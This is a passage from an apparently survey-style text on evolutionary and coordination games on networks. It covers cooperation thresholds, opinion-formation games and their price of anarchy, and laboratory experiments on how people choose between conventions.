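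The rule follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector who compete for the same vacancy. Cooperators tend to be near other cooperators because they copied one another. On average, the cooperator has exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, not counting the vacancy. This extra neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, while cooperating with k neighbours lowers it by ck, so the cooperator does better if b is greater than ck. Each extra neighbour therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, whereas the adoption threshold in coordination games does not depend on how many neighbours a player has.

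The rule assumes that everyone has k neighbours, that the population is much larger than k, and that payoffs have only a small effect on whom people copy. It also depends on how people copy. If people compare their own payoff with their neighbours' and may keep their action, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that b/c must exceed k + 2. If successful players are chosen first and then replace a random neighbour, cooperation is never favoured, because a competing cooperator and defector are then neighbours and the defector benefits directly from the cooperator's help.

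Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found an exact formula for any network, still assuming that payoffs have little effect on copying. They trace each player's action back through the people who passed it on. This chain is a random walk through the network, and the longer two players' walks take to meet, the longer their actions differ. Let tₙ be the average meeting time for two walks that start at opposite ends of a random walk of n steps. Cooperation is favoured if

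b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂.

A cooperator competes with a player two steps away for the same vacancy. The competitor bears the cost of cooperating for t₂ less time, but also has cooperating neighbours for t₃ − t₁ less time. If t₃ is greater than t₁, b/c must therefore exceed t₂/(t₃ − t₁) for cooperation to be favoured.

If everyone has k neighbours, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the three times as N − 1, N − 2 and N + N/k − 3. The critical ratio is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which approaches k as N grows. When each player has four neighbours, the ratio is about 4.3 for 100 players and 5.5 for 24. If N is 2k or less, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

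The arrangement of links can matter more than their number. On a star, cooperation is never favoured, because t₁ and t₃ are equal, but joining the hubs of two large stars lowers the critical ratio to 5/2. Allen and colleagues also calculated the ratio for 1.3 million random networks and found that 71 per cent could favour cooperation if the benefit was large enough. In all of those networks, the critical ratio was above the average number of neighbours. The ratio can be much lower when links differ in strength. If each person interacts far more with one partner than with anybody else, it approaches 1, so almost any help whose benefit exceeds its cost can spread.

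The formula also applies to coordination games, such as the earlier one that pays 3 for matching on A and 4 for matching on B. In a large network where everyone has k neighbours, this kind of copying favours A in that game only if k is above 3. With two neighbours, it favours B, the payoff-dominant convention. As k grows, the condition approaches ordinary risk dominance.

All these results are for fixed networks. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, show that cooperation can also persist when links to cooperators strengthen quickly and players sometimes experiment.

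### Tests with people

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reported an experiment with 1,229 Spanish high-school students. In it, 625 students played on a grid with four neighbours each, and 604 played on an irregular network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. The experiment used the payoffs from the grid example above, for which simulations of copying had predicted a high level of cooperation.

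Cooperation instead fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent over 51 rounds, with almost identical results on the two networks. When the researchers then shuffled everybody's neighbours in each round, cooperation started near 30 per cent. The same students had all played on the fixed networks first, so what they learned there may have affected how they played the shuffled version. The close match between the two fixed networks does not depend on the comparison with the shuffled version.

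The players did not behave like those in the models. They could see their neighbours' payoffs, but these did not predict their choices. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated, but people who had just defected responded little to their neighbours' cooperation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had already calculated that if people behave like this, the network neither helps nor hinders cooperation.

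Two years later, Rand, Nowak and colleagues, in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, found that network structure did affect cooperation. In their first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds on small rings with k = 2 and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when they were reshuffled every round. The second experiment, with 1,163 people online, tested all nine combinations of k and b/c, with each set to 2, 4 or 6, over 15 rounds. In the pooled data from the three combinations where b/c was above k, cooperation became stable. It kept declining in the others. Where cooperation was stable, cooperators formed clusters and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

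Rand and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments had not met the condition. One, for example, used b/c = 3 with four neighbours. But this does not explain the Spanish result, because the equivalent of b/c for those payoffs is (10 + 7)/(10 − 7), or about 5.67, which is more than both the four neighbours on the grid and the average of about three on the irregular network.

They suggest the teenagers may have experimented more, and note that each network was run only once. Experimenting breaks up clusters, because a person surrounded by cooperators may suddenly defect. In the online experiment, such people defected 5.1 per cent of the time when b/c was above k and 14.1 per cent otherwise. Even at the lower rate, b/c must be above 4.99 in the model on a ring with four neighbours. A ratio of 5.67 allows only a little more experimenting, so this explanation is plausible, though neither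 experiment tested it directly.

It is less clear that people in the successful experiments were copying high earners. Rand and colleagues also suggest that people may keep cooperating as long as they do no worse than if everyone defected. When b/c is above k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to meet this condition. But in the Spanish experiment, cooperation declined even though a cooperator could never earn less than zero, the payoff when everyone defected. Reciprocity may be part of the explanation, since a player with only two neighbours can respond to one of them with less effect on others. The ring experiments therefore support the rule's prediction better than they support the copying process from which the rule was derived.

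## Opinion formation as a game

An opinion game adds a private belief to the basic model. Each person states an opinion and loses utility both for departing from their belief and for disagreeing with each neighbour. Someone whose neighbours think differently therefore has to choose between stating their belief and agreeing with their neighbours.

### Averaging as a best response

Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, represent the belief of person i as a number sᵢ, such as a position on a political spectrum. The person states an opinion zᵢ, which can be any number, at a cost of

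(zᵢ − sᵢ)² + the sum of wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)² over all neighbours j,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link to neighbour j. Half the derivative of this cost is (zᵢ − sᵢ) plus the sum of wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ). It is zero at the best response, which is

zᵢ = (sᵢ + the sum of wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + the sum of wᵢⱼ).

The best response is thus a weighted average of the person's belief and the neighbours' opinions. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen had already proposed this averaging rule in 1990, modifying a model that the statistician DeGroot published in 1974. In DeGroot's model, people average their own current opinion with those of their neighbours and have no fixed belief. Everyone ends up with the same opinion if each person can influence every other, directly or through others.

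Suppose two people have beliefs 0 and 1, and the link between them has weight 1/2. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, each gives a weight of 2/3 to their belief and 1/3 to the other's opinion. In DeGroot's, let each give 2/3 to their own current opinion instead. If both start by stating their beliefs and then revise at the same time, their opinions are:

| Round | DeGroot | Friedkin and Johnsen |
|---|---|---|
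| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.333 and 0.667 | 0.333 and 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.444 and 0.556 | 0.222 and 0.778 |
| 3 | 0.481 and 0.519 | 0.259 and 0.741 |
| Limit | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

Disagreement lasts when people's beliefs are fixed. Bindel and colleagues note that repeated averaging of this kind always leads to the game's only equilibrium, whereas a coordination game has at least two.

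### Why people compromise too little

At the equilibrium of 1/4 and 3/4, each person is 1/4 away from their belief and 1/2 away from the other's opinion. Each person's cost is (1/4)² + (1/2)(1/2)² = 3/16, so the total cost is 3/8. If they stated 1/3 and 2/3 instead, each person's cost would be (1/3)² + (1/2)(1/3)² = 1/6. The total would be 1/3, the lowest possible, so the total cost at equilibrium is 9/8 of the optimum.

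The optimum is not stable, because the best response to an opinion of 2/3 is 2/9, not 1/3. Someone who moves towards a neighbour lowers the neighbour's cost as well as their own, but considers only their own.

Bindel and colleagues prove that on a network where influence runs both ways, the total cost at equilibrium is at most 9/8 times the optimum, whatever people's beliefs. A weaker bound of 2 follows from the game's potential, a function that falls whenever someone changes their opinion to reduce their own cost. The potential includes everyone's departure from their belief and counts the disagreement on each link once. The total cost counts that disagreement twice, because it adds to both people's costs, so it is at least the potential and at most twice the potential. Since the equilibrium minimises the potential, its total cost is at most twice the optimum.

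To reach 9/8, they split the beliefs into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of a matrix called the network's Laplacian. Each pattern has a number ℓ, its eigenvalue, which is larger when the pattern puts neighbours further apart. In equilibrium, people state the same pattern divided by 1 + ℓ, while in the optimum they state it divided by 1 + 2ℓ. The costs of the patterns add up, so the overall ratio cannot exceed the ratio for the worst pattern. For a pattern with eigenvalue ℓ, the ratio works out as

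1 + ℓ/(2(1 + ℓ)²),

which is highest at ℓ = 1, where it equals 9/8.

For two people, the only pattern that matters is the difference between their beliefs, and ℓ is twice the weight of the link. The ratio is therefore highest when the weight is 1/2. If the weight is 0.05 or 5, the ratio is only about 1.04, because with a weak link the penalty for disagreement is small, and with a strong one the two people nearly agree anyway. In any network with at least one link, multiplying all the weights by a suitable number makes the ratio 9/8 for some beliefs.

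The limit still holds if people care about their beliefs to different degrees, or if some of their neighbours are news outlets whose opinions never change. It is much lower than the corresponding figure for the pure coordination game, which is 3 when A is twice as good as B. But it is only a ratio, and both the equilibrium and the optimum are costly if people's beliefs are far apart.

*Bounding the inefficiency of compromise in opinion formation* (Caragiannis, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2017) studies games in which people compromise between their own belief and the opinions of a small number of acquaintances. The price of anarchy in these games depends strongly on the number of acquaintances.

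### When influence runs one way

Morris's model excluded the singer whose fans copy her clothes, because she does not care what they wear. Opinion games can include such people, but the 9/8 limit on the price of anarchy then no longer holds. Suppose 100 followers with belief 0 all listen to one celebrity with belief 1, who listens to nobody, and every link has weight 1. In equilibrium, the celebrity states 1 and each follower states 1/2. Each follower's cost is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the total is 50. If everyone stated 0, the total cost would be only 1, all of it the celebrity's. The price of anarchy in this example grows linearly with the number of followers.

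The total cost can far exceed the optimum even when no one has a huge audience. Bindel and colleagues also consider a tree in which each person listens to one other and has up to eight listeners. The person at the top has belief 1 and everyone else has belief 0. Opinions halve with each layer, so each person's cost falls to a quarter, but the number of people rises eightfold. The total cost therefore doubles with each layer, while the optimum stays below 1.

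Unequal influence contributes more to a high price of anarchy than one-way influence does. If all links have the same weight and each person listens to as many people as listen to them, the price of anarchy is at most Δ + 1, where Δ is the largest number of people anyone listens to. On a circle where each person listens only to the next, it is always below 2.

Adding links can lower the total cost at equilibrium. If the celebrity starts listening to a single follower, the celebrity moves to 2/3 and the followers to 1/3, and the total cost falls from 50 to about 22. An extra link can never lower the optimal cost, since it only adds another possible disagreement, but it can lower the equilibrium cost by changing what people say. Finding the best k links to add is NP-hard. Bindel and colleagues suggest simply making every one-way link run both ways. This at most doubles the optimal cost, and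 the limit of 9/8 then applies, so the new equilibrium costs at most 9/4 of the original optimum. In the example, the total falls to about 1. Nearly all of that is the celebrity's own cost, which used to be zero, so the celebrity, who would have to change, has no reason to want the new links.

### Opinions that must be 0 or 1

People often cannot state an average. For example, a voter has to pick one party even if their belief lies between two. *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (Ferraioli, Goldberg and Ventre, 2013) keeps the same costs and allows any belief from 0 to 1, but requires the stated opinion to be 0 or 1.

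Stating 1 instead of 0 changes the penalty for departing from a belief s by (1 − s)² − s² = 1 − 2s. A person therefore states 1 if the total weight of neighbours stating 1 exceeds that of neighbours stating 0 by more than 1 − 2s. This is a coordination game in which each person has their own threshold. If every link has weight 1, the difference between the two totals is a whole number, while 1 − 2s lies between −1 and 1. A person's belief then determines what they state only when their neighbours are evenly split, apart from ties that can arise when s is 0 or 1.

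When opinions are discrete, the price of anarchy is unbounded. Suppose all five members of a committee believe 0 but state 1. Each incurs a penalty of 1 for departing from their belief. A member who alone stated 0 would incur a penalty of 4 for disagreeing with four colleagues, so nobody switches. If everyone stated 0, there would be no penalties. The equilibrium at 1 does not exist when opinions are continuous, because the best response to four colleagues at 1 is 0.8. The members would move down in small steps and converge to 0.

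Chierichetti, Kleinberg and Oren (2013), in *On Discrete Preferences and Coordination*, compare this kind of equilibrium to a superstition that everyone professes although they would all prefer another opinion. The committee can sometimes escape by agreeing to switch together. This fails if one member really does favour the opinion that everyone states, and people care more about matching a single colleague than about stating their own belief. That member won't switch, so anyone who did would still disagree with at least one colleague and be worse off. With n members, the total cost of this equilibrium is n − 1 times the optimum.

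The best equilibrium has a much lower cost. The same argument from the potential shows that the price of stability is at most 2. Ferraioli and colleagues show that a star network can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose a person with belief 0 is at the centre of a star with 100 contacts, 99 of whom have belief 1, and each link has weight 1/100. The contacts always state their beliefs because their links are weak. For the person at the centre, stating 0 has a cost of 0.99 and stating 1 has a cost of 1.01, so they state 0. The total cost is then 1.98, since the disagreement also adds 0.99 to the contacts' costs. If the person at the centre stated 1, the total would be 1.02.

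If all weights are whole numbers, the price of stability is 1. Someone who would lower their own cost by switching to their belief has at least as much support for it among their neighbours as against it, so the switch does not raise the neighbours' total cost. Someone who would lower their own cost by giving up their belief joins a majority of their neighbours, so the neighbours' total cost also falls. Either switch would lower the total cost, so nobody can have one available at the optimum, which is therefore an equilibrium.

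### How quickly binary opinions settle

With equal weights, people who switch one at a time to a better opinion soon reach an equilibrium. Ferraioli and colleagues show that one can replace each belief with 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1 without changing anyone's best responses. Each switch then lowers the potential by at least 1/2. The potential always lies between 0 and the number of people plus the number of links, so the number of switches is at most twice that sum. For a committee of 20 in which everyone influences everyone else, the limit is 420 switches.

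Unequal weights can make the process exponentially long. Ferraioli and colleagues construct a chain of six-person groups in which each group goes through twice as many cycles of switching as the one before. With ten groups, the strongest link must be over 500 million times as strong as the weakest. The example also needs an adversary to choose who revises next, and they leave open whether a random order could be as slow.

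Under the logit rule, the mixing time depends on the network's cutwidth. When people are arranged in a line, the weights of the links that cross each gap between consecutive people can be added up. The cutwidth is the smallest value that the largest of these sums can take across all arrangements. With weights of 1, the cutwidth is 2 for 20 people on a ring and 100 for 20 people who all influence one another. When neither opinion has an advantage, the cutwidth equals Montanari and Saberi's barrier Γ, the most disagreement that a population meets on its easiest path from all 0 to all 1.

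Ferraioli and colleagues prove that the mixing time grows at most exponentially in β times the cutwidth. If everyone has a belief of 1/2 and β is high enough, it also grows at least that fast. When β is at most 1 divided by the product of the largest weight and the largest number of neighbours, the mixing time, counted in individual revisions, is at most proportional to n log n.

A population can settle quickly under best responses even when it converges slowly under the logit rule. With best responses, it can stop at the first equilibrium it reaches, but under the logit rule it must also move between equilibria to reach its long-run distribution. A committee whose members all influence one another may therefore agree within a few rounds and then take an extremely long time to change its mind.

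### More than two options

Chierichetti and colleagues introduced discrete preference games, in which people choose from any finite list of options with a distance between each pair. The penalty for a person who prefers option s but chooses z is γ times the distance from s to z, plus 1 − γ times the total distance from z to the neighbours' choices. (They write α for γ, but here α already stands for the payoff gain.) The price of stability is at most 2, by the same argument as before.

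With two options at distance 1, the highest possible price of stability changes with γ in an unusual way:

| Weight on own preference, γ | Highest price of stability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | 1 |
| 0.51 | 1.92 |
| 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 |

A game between two people who prefer different options explains the first jump in the ratio. At γ = 0.51, giving in has a cost of 0.51 and disagreeing costs each person 0.49, so neither gives in and the total cost is 0.98. If one of them gave in, the total would be 0.51. As γ rises towards 2/3, the cost of giving in rises and the cost of disagreeing falls, until the total is the same whether one person gives in or neither does. Just above 2/3, a person will hold out against two neighbours instead of one, and the ratio jumps again.

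With more than two options, the price of stability depends on the structure of the distances between them. If the options form a tree and the distance is the number of steps between them, the price of stability is 1 whenever γ is at most 1/2. Chierichetti and colleagues give the example of choosing what to study at college, where genetics and plant breeding both belong to biology, and biology is closer to physics than to literature. A political spectrum is a simpler tree with no branches.

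Costs proportional to distance lead people to choose a median, whereas squared costs lead them to choose a mean. Suppose someone who prefers position 0 has neighbours at 4 and 9, and γ is 1/2. The person's own cost is lowest at 4, the median of the three positions. For the total cost, the neighbours' positions count twice, but the median of 0, 4, 4, 9 and 9 is still 4. With squared costs, the person's own cost would be lowest at about 4.3 and the total cost at about 5.2, the means of the same two lists. On any tree, when γ is at most 1/2, some option minimises both the person's own cost and the total cost. People can therefore move from an optimum to an equilibrium without raising the total cost.

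This fails if the options lie on a circle. For example, three options can divide a circle of 31 positions so that A is 10 steps from both B and C, which are 11 steps from each other. Suppose someone who prefers A has one neighbour firmly committed to B and another to C. With γ = 1/2, this person's cost is 10 at A and 10.5 at B, so they stay at A. But the total cost for all three people is 20 if the person stays and 16 if they move to B. On larger circles of this kind, the ratio approaches 4/3, and for some more complicated sets of distances it comes close to 2.

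Finding an equilibrium is easy when γ is at most 1/2, all links have equal weight and everyone has a neighbour, because everyone choosing the same option is an equilibrium. *Computational Aspects of Equilibria in Discrete Preference Games* (Lolakapuri, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2019) proves that finding one is PLS-complete for any γ above 1/2, even if nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbours. Cai and Daskalakis's hard examples included links on which players wanted to differ, but in these games everyone wants to be close to their neighbours.

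In the proof, each person has two options of their own, and one person's first option is slightly closer to a neighbour's second option than to the neighbour's first. Extra neighbours ensure that everyone chooses from their own pair. People then solve the local max-cut problem by trying to be close to their neighbours. The number of options here grows with the number of people, which is rare in politics or technology. But if links can have different weights, the problem is PLS-complete even with a fixed number of options whose distances are all 1 or 2.

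Lolakapuri and colleagues also give fast methods for two cases that seem more realistic. In one, the options form a tree. In the other, each option is a set of positions on several issues, and the distance between two options is the sum of their distances on each issue. These methods work even if influence runs one way. For other distances, a game with one-way influence may have no equilibrium in which each person sticks to one option.

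### Do people state opinions strategically?

Bindel and colleagues chose squared costs because the best response is then an averaging rule that sociologists were already using. Evidence that people average their opinions therefore does not show that they are trying to avoid the cost of disagreement. They may average because they think their friends know something. In that case their beliefs change as well as the opinions they express, disagreement is not a cost in itself, and the 9/8 limit does not apply to their welfare.

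Physicists usually study opinions without payoffs. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann et al., 2026) reviews this research. In the voter model, a randomly chosen person copies a randomly chosen neighbour. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, an opinion's chance of taking over equals its initial share, so an opinion that starts with 60 per cent support wins 60 per cent of the time. In the majority-rule model, a random group meets and all its members adopt the majority's opinion. With groups of three, an opinion that starts with 60 per cent support is almost certain to win in a large population.

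The rule for ties can reverse this result. Serge Galam assumed that in groups with an even number of members, a tie preserves the status quo. With groups of four, a reform then needs about 77 per cent initial support to win. If it starts with 70 per cent, its support falls to about 65, 57 and 42 per cent over the next three rounds.

Following the majority of one's neighbours is close to a best response in the binary opinion game with equal weights, but the voter model's rule is not. In the voter model, someone with nine neighbours on 0 and one on 1 adopts 1 a tenth of the time. Under the logit rule with β = 1, a person with a belief of 1/2 would choose 1 about three times in 10,000. Experiments could therefore help distinguish the models by measuring how the chance of switching depends on the share of neighbours who disagree. According to Starnini and colleagues, the results so far conflict.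 Minorities had disproportionately large influence in some experiments and disproportionately small influence in others, and in one analysis the relationship was hard to distinguish from the voter model's straight line. Differences in setting may partly explain this, since some experiments used people without strong prior opinions and others exposed people to views that contradicted their own.

Experiments with continuous opinions only partly fit the averaging rule. Chacoma and Zanette found that people most often kept their opinion, sometimes compromised and sometimes adopted the other person's. Their choice depended on the difference in confidence between the two people, not on the distance between their opinions. Under the averaging rule, people would compromise almost every time and move further when their opinions were further apart. Different weights on beliefs could explain why confident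 people move less, but not why so many do not move at all.

Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s are better evidence for a social cost. Some participants gave obviously wrong answers to easy questions after others had done so, and it is unlikely that they all thought the others knew better. But Asch also found that a single dissenter greatly weakened the majority's influence. In the binary opinion game with equal weights, one dissenter among seven neighbours only reduces the majority's margin from seven to five, which is still far too large for any belief to outweigh. The q-voter model, in which a person switches only if q randomly chosen neighbours all agree, fits this finding better, although it has no payoffs.

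Data on whole populations do little to settle the question. Starnini and colleagues report that the distribution of opinions in European surveys is very stable, even though individuals often change their minds, and that it rarely shows consensus or complete polarisation. These findings count against DeGroot's model and the basic voter model as full accounts, and they are compatible with fixed beliefs. But a version of the voter model also reproduces the distribution of county vote shares in American presidential elections from 1980 to 2012.

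Comparing what people say in public with what they do in private would be more informative. In a secret ballot, people face no penalty for disagreeing with their friends, so people in an opinion game should vote according to their beliefs. If their friends have really persuaded them, their votes should match what they say in public. Starnini and colleagues note that people who hide their views can cause surprises in secret ballots, which is consistent with the game. They also note that people sometimes exaggerate their views in public, for example when negotiating. This is also strategic, but the averaging rule cannot produce it, because the best response always lies within the range of a person's belief and their neighbours' opinions.

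## Experiments with people

In a laboratory, researchers can assign people at random to places in a network and pay them according to the rules of a coordination game. Random assignment makes it unlikely that behaviour differs between two networks because different kinds of people joined them. Field trials give up some of this control to study choices that matter more to participants.

### Which convention wins

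In *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000) tested whether the network affects the choice between a safe convention and a better one. Students in Karlsruhe chose between two actions for 20 rounds. In the notation used so far, a player earned 80 for A against A, 60 for A against B, 10 for B against A and 90 for B against B. A is therefore risk-dominant, B is payoff-dominant, and the adoption threshold q is 30/(70 + 30) = 0.3. Players earned the average over their neighbours, which gives the same best responses as the sum. They knew the payoffs and how many neighbours they had, and after each round they saw how many neighbours had chosen each action. Players on a circle or lattice did not know the shape or size of the network.

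Eight groups played on each network, and a group could reach both conventions at different times:

| Network | Players | On A in round 1 | On A over all rounds | Groups that reached all-A | Groups that reached all-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 3 | 25% | 12% | 1 | 8 |
| Circle, two neighbours | 8 | 31% | 28% | 2 | 5 |
| Circle, four neighbours | 16 | 47% | 34% | 1 | 4 |
| Lattice, four neighbours | 16 | 51% | 61% | 5 | 1 |

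The payoff-dominant convention, B, was much more common than A in the closed groups of three. A was more common on the circle of eight than in these groups, as theories of local interaction suggest, but the difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.19). The circle also had more players, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having separate neighbourhoods.

The same researchers had found a much larger effect in an earlier study, Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), *Coordination and local interaction*. Each player earned the lower of the payoffs from two neighbours, so a single neighbour on A cut a B-player's earnings to 10. Seven of the eight closed groups of three reached B. Players chose A 75 per cent of the time on circles of eight, compared with 15 per cent in the closed groups. All eight circles reached the all-A convention at some point, but according to the more detailed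 account only four ended there. Risk dominance thus predicted behaviour best when players earned only the lower of their two payoffs, which is not how payoffs work in a local interaction game.

The results for 16 players are harder to reconcile with the theory. The contagion threshold is 1/2 on a circle and 1/4 on a four-neighbour grid. With q = 0.3, A should therefore spread from two adjacent players on the circle, but on the grid it should need errors or a large initial share. Instead, A did significantly better on the grid. About half the players on both networks started on A, and a player with two of four neighbours on A does better by choosing A. If players had always chosen best responses, most groups on either network would probably have reached all-A within a few rounds, but half of the circles reached all-B.

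Berninghaus and colleagues explain the difference between the two networks by how often players saw their neighbours change action. A player's neighbours are often one another's neighbours on the circle but never on the lattice, and this overlap steadies their choices. When the researchers simulated both networks with the same rule of behaviour, simulated players changed action in 50 per cent of rounds on the lattice and 27 per cent on the circle. In the experiment the figures were closer, at 14 and 11 per cent. But participants who had seen more changes around them were more likely to choose the safe action, A, even when the same number of neighbours had just chosen A. The network may therefore affect which convention players settle on by making neighbours look unreliable, an effect that standard best-response models leave out.

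In other experiments, participants have mostly tended towards the payoff-dominant convention. Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, found this tendency in all three kinds of network, and people chose the payoff-dominant action significantly more often in small-world networks than in the other two. Frey, Corten and Buskens (2012), in *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, found that experienced participants coordinated on the payoff-dominant convention even though it was risk-dominated. Inexperienced groups had to reach a convention by adapting their choices, and the network did not affect how likely they were to reach the payoff-dominant one.

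People's knowledge of the network also affects how they play. In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) compared participants who knew the whole network with others who did not. When the game had several equilibria, participants were strongly attracted to the one with the highest total payoff. But those who were unsure of the network, as many people in large real networks are, found it much harder to coordinate on a demanding, efficient equilibrium.

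In *Contagion: An Experimental Study*, Corbae and Duffy (2000) designed an experiment to test whether people abandon a good convention once it becomes risky. At first the same action was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and then the payoffs changed so that the other action became risk-dominant. They compared Ellison's local interaction with uniform matching to study how an action that pays everyone less can spread through an economy.

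The long-run theory concerns rare errors over very long periods, so these experiments do not refute it. Twenty rounds may be too few for errors to undo what the players establish at the start. But the experiments suggest that first impressions and attempts to reach the better outcome usually matter more than risk dominance within a laboratory session. Berninghaus and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups that expected to play for more rounds were more likely to reach the payoff-dominant convention. Players who react only to the previous round would have no reason to care how many rounds remain.

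### How people revise

The Karlsruhe data also show how often people depart from best responses and the size of the loss each time. The table covers the two networks in which each player has four neighbours. The loss is the payoff a player would give up by making the wrong choice if all neighbours repeated their last action.

| Neighbours on A in the last round | Best response | Loss from an error | Errors on the circle | Errors on the lattice |
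|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 30 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | B | 5 | 9% | 21% |
| 2 | A | 20 | 47% | 42% |
| 3 | A | 45 | 12% | 20% |
| 4 | A | 70 | 3% | 2% |

A constant mistake rate cannot produce these figures. The logit rule fits them better, because people rarely err when their neighbours agree and an error would lose them a lot. But the rule predicts the most errors where the loss is 5, whereas people made far more where it was 20. They behaved as if their threshold were about one half instead of 0.3, following the majority of their neighbours and splitting evenly when there was no majority. At a threshold of one half neither action is risk-dominant, which helps explain why A did not take over the circles.

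Players may sometimes have chosen B to lead the group to it. When half of their neighbours were on A, players on the four-neighbour circle chose A 48 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and 60 per cent in the last ten, when fewer rounds remained and there was less to gain from giving up money to persuade others. Players also tended to repeat their previous choice. With two of four neighbours on A, those who had just used A chose it again 76 per cent of the time, while those who had just used B switched to A 33 per cent of the time.

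People choose best responses much more often when they know less about the game. In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) placed groups of 20 on a circle, each person with four neighbours, for 150 rounds. In each round, everyone chose red or blue and earned one unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour. Half the players also earned a bonus for choosing red and the other half for choosing blue, and each player had two neighbours of each type. Players saw their neighbours' last choices, but did not know the network, other people's payoffs or how long the game would last. Across this experiment and a second one described below, 96 per cent of choices were best responses.

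The remaining 4 per cent determined the outcome. Suppose all players choose the colour that earns them a bonus. With a bonus of one unit, each earns 2 + 1 = 3 and would earn 2 by switching, so nobody has a reason to switch. But if one like-coloured neighbour switches by mistake, a player earns 2 by staying and 3 by switching. Two such mistakes can therefore lead everybody to end up on one colour. With a bonus of three units, a player whose neighbour made this mistake would earn 4 by staying and 3 by switching, so the mistake does not spread.

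All three groups with the small bonus soon agreed on one colour, while all three with the large bonus stayed divided for the whole session. A model without errors predicts lasting division in both cases, which is wrong for the small bonus. The logit rule, with β estimated at 1.5, predicted both outcomes. At that value, a player makes an error 18 per cent of the time when it lowers their payoff by one unit, and 1 per cent of the time when it lowers it by three. A divided group of 20 would so make between three and four errors per round with the small bonus, and one every four or five rounds with the large one.

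*A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) also found that errors became rarer as they became more costly. As the logit rule assumes, errors showed little sign of clustering in time or among neighbours. But some people made more errors than others, and error rates varied with recent earnings in ways that suggest trial and error.

The second experiment by Mäs and Helbing showed that a model can predict nearly every individual choice and still be wrong about the group's behaviour. They kept the circle but linked each player only to people who preferred the other colour. If everybody starts with their favoured colour, nobody matches, so everyone's best response is to switch. They then mismatch again and should keep swapping colours, like the players who revise simultaneously in the section on revision rules. With the small bonus, random errors at the observed rate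 should leave this cycle intact for all 150 rounds. In the experiment, all three groups escaped it quickly and agreed on a colour. People evidently noticed that their neighbours kept changing colour and stopped expecting them to repeat their last choice.

When participants know the whole game, their errors look more deliberate. In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) ran 12 sessions in Hong Kong, each with 20 people who all played one another for 200 rounds. In one version, 11 players earned 57 points on average if everyone used the first action and 43 if everyone used the second. The other nine earned 33 and 67, respectively. A mismatched pair earned nothing. Participants knew both groups' payoffs and saw each round how many people had chosen each action.

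More than 92 per cent of choices were best responses, and the errors were frequent enough to move every session out of at least one equilibrium. These errors differed from the usual models in several ways:

- People who had just made an error made another in the next round about half the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent of the time after a best response. A typical run of errors therefore lasted about two rounds.
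- Errors became less common as the session went on.
- When the first action was everyone's best response, members of the group that disliked it departed from it 18 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the version. Members of the group that liked it did so 1 to 7 per cent of the time.

In exit surveys, some participants said that they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current convention.

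Lim and Neary conclude that the chance of an error fell as the payoff from the best response rose, but did not depend on the payoff from the wrong action. This contradicts the logit rule, in which only the difference between the two payoffs matters. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that errors persist. The logit rule partly predicts the higher error rate in the group that disliked a convention, because those people lose less by leaving it. Both payoffs also depend on how many people use each action. Within one group, as long as the best response stays the same, one payoff rises in exact proportion to the fall in the other, so a regression can hardly separate their effects.

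The error rate may also depend on the range of payoffs people are used to. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, drew the payoffs of coordination games from wider or narrower ranges. People coordinated more often when the range was narrow. Frydman and Nunnari attribute this to an efficient use of limited attention, and trace nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise. If they are right, a value of β estimated in one experiment may not apply to another with different stakes.

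The logit rule is thus a better description than a constant mistake rate, especially when people see only their neighbours' choices and have little chance to plan. Both models fail when people use errors to push others towards an outcome they prefer. This bears on Bergin and Lipman's objection that error rates may depend on how satisfied people are with a convention. On the Karlsruhe circle with two neighbours, players whose neighbours both used A departed from it 11 per cent of the time, at a loss of 70, while those whose neighbours both used B departed from it 4 per cent of the time, at a loss of 30. The error with the larger loss was more common, and it led towards the better convention. The difference disappeared on the larger circle and reversed on the lattice, so dissatisfaction may explain some errors but not error rates in general.

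### Conventions without a better option

Many conventions involve a choice among equally good options, such as what to call a new object. The naming game models this kind of choice. In each round, linked players form pairs, and both players in a pair see the same picture and propose a name for it. They earn money if the names match and lose money otherwise, and then they see each other's answer. Because players can invent any name, a group may begin with almost as many candidate names as members.

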